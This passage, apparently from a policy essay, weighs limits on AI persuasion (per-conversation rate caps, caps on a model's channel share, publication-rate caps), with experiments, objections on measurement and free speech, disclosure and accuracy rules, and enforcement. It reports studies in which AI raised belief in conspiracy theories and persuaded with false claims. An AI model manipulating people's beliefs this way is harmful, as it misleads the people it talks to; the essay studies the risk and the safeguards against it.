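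Hackenburg and colleagues tested a rate limit within conversations in their 2026 experiments. They restricted an AI to the length and speed of a debater's messages, about 50 words every 90 seconds. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14. It was no longer more persuasive than debaters the researchers had coached.

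Cutting the AI's claims by two-thirds therefore reduced its effect by less than a third. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI arguments against conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when the AI made one-third fewer claims. A per-conversation limit removes AI's advantage over skilled people but leaves most of its influence.

A cap on the total number of persuasive conversations may prevent lasting change better than a rate limit. Suppose a company accepts a lasting shift of at most five points in a person's views on any topic, and each conversation causes a lasting shift of 1.9 points. If these shifts add up, its AI could have at most two such conversations with each person on a topic. A limit of one a week would be too loose, since it allows 52 a year.

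Fading matters more when the concern is a particular date. One conversation shortly before an election could move a voter by more than five points, and most of that shift would remain on election day. The company would then have to rule out such conversations in the final weeks. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns are already experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Messages are easy to count.

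The second possible limit is on one model's share of a source or channel, such as the answers a search engine gives, similar to the caps on broadcasters' television audiences. If writers choose their models independently, the chance that two of them both use that model is the square of its share. Reducing its share from 60% to 30% cuts that chance from 36% to 9%. The gain in variety would be smaller if the other models write similarly.

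A share limit also protects people's access to corrections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Somebody who gets every answer from one model may never see the correction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer of a dominant model could also bias debates by choosing which positions the model will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it.

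The third is a limit on the rate of publication. It suits harms that depend on the daily flow, such as the load on moderators that arXiv's cap addresses. It would not stop AI-written text from building up, because pages stay online. To keep its AI-written share below 30%, a site would have to keep the AI-written share of new pages below 30%. A fixed daily cap on AI-written pages would not ensure this if people began to write less.

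### Measurement, free speech and the counter

The most basic objection to a limit is that the danger may be too small to justify one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects persuasion to be harder in the real world than in tests. Even Hackenburg and colleagues accept that conversations as long as those in their study are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

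This is a good reason not to impose strict caps now. It is weaker evidence against a slow shift, which would be hard to notice if nearly everyone used the same few chatbots and nobody was left for comparison. Developers could start by measuring such shifts, for example by regularly comparing the opinions of people randomly assigned to different versions of a chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did.

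Influence on beliefs is hard to measure, however, because nobody can tell how much of one person's change of mind came from a chatbot, and an informative answer may persuade even when it isn't meant to. A limit would therefore have to count exposure, such as conversations in which someone has instructed the AI to argue for a position. Experiments with large groups could then estimate how much each conversation changes people's beliefs. This count would still miss persuasion that nobody asked for, so the comparisons between versions would remain necessary.

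The free speech objection is that a cap restricts what people may hear as well as what an AI may say. A cap could also block useful persuasion, such as arguments against conspiracy theories. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. On that view, the case for a limit is strongest when the AI hides its purpose and weakest when people have knowingly asked for an argument.

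Disclosure might make some caps unnecessary. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect by at least two points on all 60 issues tested. A simple label had little effect. *Just the Facts* found no detectable change when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but its margin of error included a six-point reduction, so the two results may not conflict.

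Another alternative is to set rules on accuracy. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Readers cannot easily check accuracy themselves. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were poor at recognizing when an AI's claims were wrong, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. But accuracy rules do not protect variety in what people believe, and a model that follows them could still shift opinions by choosing which true facts to mention.

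Where a cap is still necessary, basing it on the number of messages, regardless of the opinion they express, would interfere less with free speech. A developer's limit on its own model is also easier to defend than a government's limit on everyone's models.

Enforcing the cap would require someone to count each person's persuasive conversations, and a record of people's political conversations would be dangerous. A government that kept the record could misuse it, and a developer that kept it would be policing its own influence. A counter on the user's device could store the number of persuasive conversations without their content. But it would miss conversations on other devices, and people who use several chatbots could exceed the cap without any one company knowing.

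The other stocks are easier to count. A website can record how its new pages were written, if authors are honest, and a search engine's operator knows which model produced each answer. Independent researchers can estimate AI's share of the whole web from public copies of it, without collecting data about its readers.
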